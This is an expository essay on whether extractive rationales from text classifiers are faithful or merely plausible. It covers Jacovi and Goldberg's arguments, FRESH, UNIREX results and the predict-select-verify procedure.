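Jacovi and Goldberg judge rationales by three uses, one of which is dispute. In a dispute, someone objects to a decision because the model ignored relevant words or because the displayed words should have led to another outcome. Their example is a long review that calls a book holder strong and sturdy but too expensive. Two imaginary models both label it *positive*, but one displays only the word "nice" and the other displays longer passages that read like a summary. "Nice" fits the label perfectly, but the selector must already have predicted *positive* to choose it from such a mixed review. A person who suspects that the model overlooked the holder's sturdiness cannot tell from that word. The longer rationale looks like a safer basis for an objection, though its selector could also have predicted the label first.

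A developer debugging a model wants to know whether it relied on the wrong part of the text or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part, because the remedies differ. If the rationale displays "disappointed", the developer will assume the second and perhaps collect more reviews that contain "not disappointed", which would leave the association between Iran and negative reviews in place. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) goes further and calls implausible explanations the really useful ones. That is true of "sequel" in the running example, but an implausible rationale can also simply be bad.

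Advice is different, because the user does not know the correct answer. Some users will trust the model and learn from the words it displays. Others will use the words to decide how far to trust it, for example by doubting a rationale made up of punctuation. Plausibility helps the second group if rationales look better when the model is right. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, although the highlights do not reflect how the model works. They used the example to show that better user performance is not evidence of faithfulness. It also suggests a drawback of training for plausibility, since users can't spot errors from rationales that look good on every text.

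### Reasons to want plausible rationales

Jain and colleagues consider faithfulness and plausibility compatible but "not necessarily correlative", and they treat plausibility as a secondary aim. As evidence, they report that people could often label film reviews from FRESH's rationales. Those rationales came from another classifier's importance scores, not from human marks, so their plausibility was a by-product. Jacovi and Goldberg object to pursuing plausibility, but not to a faithful rationale that happens to convince people.

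Chan and colleagues do pursue plausibility, and hold that an explanation must be both faithful and plausible to be meaningful. Their results on film-review sentences suggest that improving one need not reduce the other. The table compares versions of UNIREX that all trained the classifier on comprehensiveness and sufficiency but took the rationales from different sources.

| Source of the rationales | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with human marks (AUPRC) |
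|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | .171 | .327 | 44.9 |
| Human marks | .232 | .249 | 100.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | .292 | .171 | 48.1 |
| Separate selector trained on human marks | .319 | .167 | 85.8 |

Using the human marks directly gave worse deletion scores than Integrated Gradients, but a selector trained to imitate the marks scored about as well as Integrated Gradients and agreed far better with people. However, the classifier was trained on these same deletion scores, so the table cannot show that it learned to rely on the marked words in normal use.

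Others defend plausibility on more general grounds. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls it necessary for all purposes of explainable AI. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) holds that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and therefore useful. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, keeps it as a requirement because it helps people accept and interpret explanations.

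As the argument from intelligibility holds, a rationale nobody can read is useless, like the fragments of court judgments that the lawyers rejected. This is a good reason to prefer short, connected passages, but it doesn't require a model to give the same reasons that people would. "Sequel" is readable, and people would reject it only because it is a bad reason to call a film dull. Plausibility can't be necessary for all purposes either, since a developer learns more from "sequel" than from "the story is dull".

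In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a main source for Jacovi and Goldberg, Miller argues that if the goal is to create trust, simplicity and other qualities that help people accept an explanation may deserve as much weight as its likelihood of being true, or more. Jacovi and Goldberg could accept this and reply that the explainer, not the user, benefits from trust that does not depend on accuracy.

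The best evidence that users want plausibility comes from interviews in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), where users cared about practical comprehensibility and never asked how the algorithm worked. But people who aren't interested in how a model works can still expect what they are told about it to be true. One of the experts interviewed warned that in critical medical applications "it may be more fatal if one has a false explanation".

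Several works ask for plausibility despite its risks. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) calls for explanations that are both plausible and faithful, but warns that a plausible, unfaithful one may deceive users. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which proposes a rubric for rating explanations, notes the concern about deception but still scores plausibility, so that raters can mark down a justification whose evidence they find implausible.

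Plausible rationales may also save time. Jain and colleagues suggest that people who classify documents could read only the extracted passages. These readers make the decision themselves and use the rationale as a reading aid, so nobody mistakes it for the reason behind a model's output. However, the selector may leave something out. On MultiRC, readers were much less accurate with FRESH's rationales than with the human ones. If the reader is instead checking a model's label, Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies again, because a passage selected to support the label will tend to confirm it.

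### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

Jain and colleagues describe FRESH as "faithful by construction", because the predictor had no other text. People can read this phrase as either of two claims:

- Only these words reached the predictor.
- These words are why the system produced its label.

The design guarantees that only the selected text reaches the predictor, so if the selection stays the same, changing the rest of the review can't affect the output. Testing a claim about why the system made its decision also requires rerunning the selector. Suppose the selector picks "the story is dull" and the predictor outputs *negative*. If replacing "sequel" with "film" makes the selector pick "looks lovely" instead, and the output changes to *positive*, then the label depended on "sequel", even though that word never reached the predictor.

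Zheng and colleagues compare rationales to the embeddings in an ordinary image classifier. The classifier's last layer receives only an embedding, a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. The embedding fully determines the output, and similar images have similar embeddings, but researchers rarely present it as an explanation because they don't understand how the earlier layers produced it. Zheng and colleagues think the same standard should apply to rationales. They ask what is interpretable about a model if neither its selector nor its predictor is.

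One advantage of rationales is that people can read the selected words and notice when a predictor outputs *positive* from "the story is dull", which they can't do with a list of numbers. But this only lets them examine the predictor. In their 2020 paper, Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherent interpretability" as a claim that needs proof, and testing such models the same way as any other explanation method.

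### Summary or evidence

People readily attribute intentions to things that have none. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel in which participants described moving shapes as if they had feelings and aims. Readers of a rationale similarly assume that something selected the words for a purpose, and Jacovi and Goldberg think that they will assume one of two:

- **Summary.** The model selected the words before it had decided on a label, and they contain everything that the decision used.
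- **Evidence.** The model decided first and then selected words that support the decision.

In both cases, readers expect the words to be sufficient for the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg call a faithful explanation *aligned* if the model works the way readers assume.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that select-then-predict models don't guarantee that the selected words are either a summary of the input or evidence for a decision already made. Although the selection comes first, the words may not be a summary, because the selector is trained on the task and can predict a label, then choose words that will make the predictor output it. The words also aren't evidence for a decision already made, because the official prediction comes after the selection. A selector with no access to the task could produce a true summary, but Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no such model in 2021. FRESH doesn't qualify,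 because its selector uses scores from a classifier trained on the labels.

### Predict, select, verify

Jacovi and Goldberg's alternative, predict-select-verify, openly adopts the evidence reading:

1. The predictor reads the complete text and outputs a label.
2. The selector proposes some words from the text.
3. The predictor reads only those words. The rationale passes if the label is the same as before.

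The predictor outputs the label before the selector runs, so the selector can't influence it. Accuracy doesn't fall, because the predictor uses the whole text. Jacovi and Goldberg also train the predictor on randomly masked inputs, because it has to handle fragments as well as whole texts.

The check is easy to pass. The predictor that depends on "sequel" still favoured *negative* when given only "the story is dull", so that rationale passes too, although the original prediction barely depended on it. A selector trained on human marks would select those words, so the check accepts the kind of plausible rationale that Jacovi and Goldberg warn about. If the predictor outputs *negative* by default, even "the" may pass. Passing shows that the selected words are enough to produce the label, but the predictor originally had the whole text and may have used other words. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge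 that the rationale need not contain all the evidence and that many selections can pass.

To find more meaningful ones, they ask why the predictor chose its label *c* over another label that the user had in mind. Let *f* be the label that the predictor outputs for a text. The user marks a passage *h* that supports the other label. If *f*(*h*) is not that label, the predictor does not treat the passage as the user does. If it is, a program searches for the shortest addition that restores the original label:

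minimise |*h* + *h*_Δ|, subject to |*h*_Δ| > 0 and *f*(*h* + *h*_Δ) = *c*

For the review of the sequel, the user might mark "looks lovely", and the predictor would then output *positive*. Adding the single word "sequel" would change the label back to *negative* and expose the fault.

This procedure improves on the simple check for all three uses. Someone who disputes the label learns whether their passage counted as evidence, a developer learns what led the predictor to the wrong label, and a person seeking advice learns what outweighed the other side. However, several additions can be equally short. In one of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, the predictor labelled a news story about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology instead of business. It predicted *business* when given the article without the headline, but adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline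 reversed the prediction. The search also tries every possible addition, which is feasible for a news item of about 30 words, but a film review of 774 tokens with two words marked has about 300,000 possible additions of two words and 76 million of three.

Zheng and colleagues object that masked sentences are out-of-distribution, so the predictor may respond to them arbitrarily. Training on masked inputs should reduce this problem, but it doesn't make such inputs natural. Zheng and colleagues also prefer rationales that come before the prediction, from a selector that collects the relevant information without favouring a label. Jacovi and Goldberg present only illustrative examples, all model errors that they picked for the purpose, so it is unknown whether their method would help users dispute, debug or take advice more successfully.

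### Faithfulness by degree

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg criticised researchers for treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and then refuting methods with counterexamples. An explanation approximates what the model does, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and asked for criteria to determine when a method is faithful enough to be useful.

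They suggested grading faithfulness either by model and task or by region of input. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or faithful for some texts within a task but not for others. Suppose that a system always displays words of praise or complaint, and that its classifier relies on such words except in reviews of sequels, which make up 5% of the total. The rationales would be faithful for 95% of reviews. That average would be misleadingly reassuring, because the failures would all occur in the reviews where the classifier is faulty. Grading by region would reveal this only if someone thought to separate the sequels.

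Deletion scores are a matter of degree and have no threshold for "faithful enough". *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* reports that some researchers think any lack of faithfulness can mislead, while others accept approximate explanations for particular users and tasks. *A Unified Study* objects that the true reasons for a neural network's output are still unknown, and recommends that researchers not claim faithfulness until they solve this problem.

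*From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026) questions the tests themselves. It starts from three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified behind existing tests and argues that they fail for language models:

- **Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.** A language model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt.
- **Similar inputs receive similar decisions only if the reasoning is similar.** Removing a comma can change a language model's answer.
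- **Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.** A language model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training.

These objections weaken particular tests more than the idea that faithfulness comes in degrees. If answers vary between runs, researchers can get a graded result by measuring how often a rationale passes a test over many runs. And if a model gives the same answer after its quoted evidence is removed, that is some evidence that the quotation was unfaithful, as *From Plausible to Actionable* concedes.

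It recommends also judging explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make informed decisions and act on them. Actionability is meant to complement faithfulness, because "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". But one proposed use depends much less on faithfulness. A language model would give a doctor the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses, and the doctor would make the decision. The doctor could check each item against the patient's records without knowing why the model had picked it.
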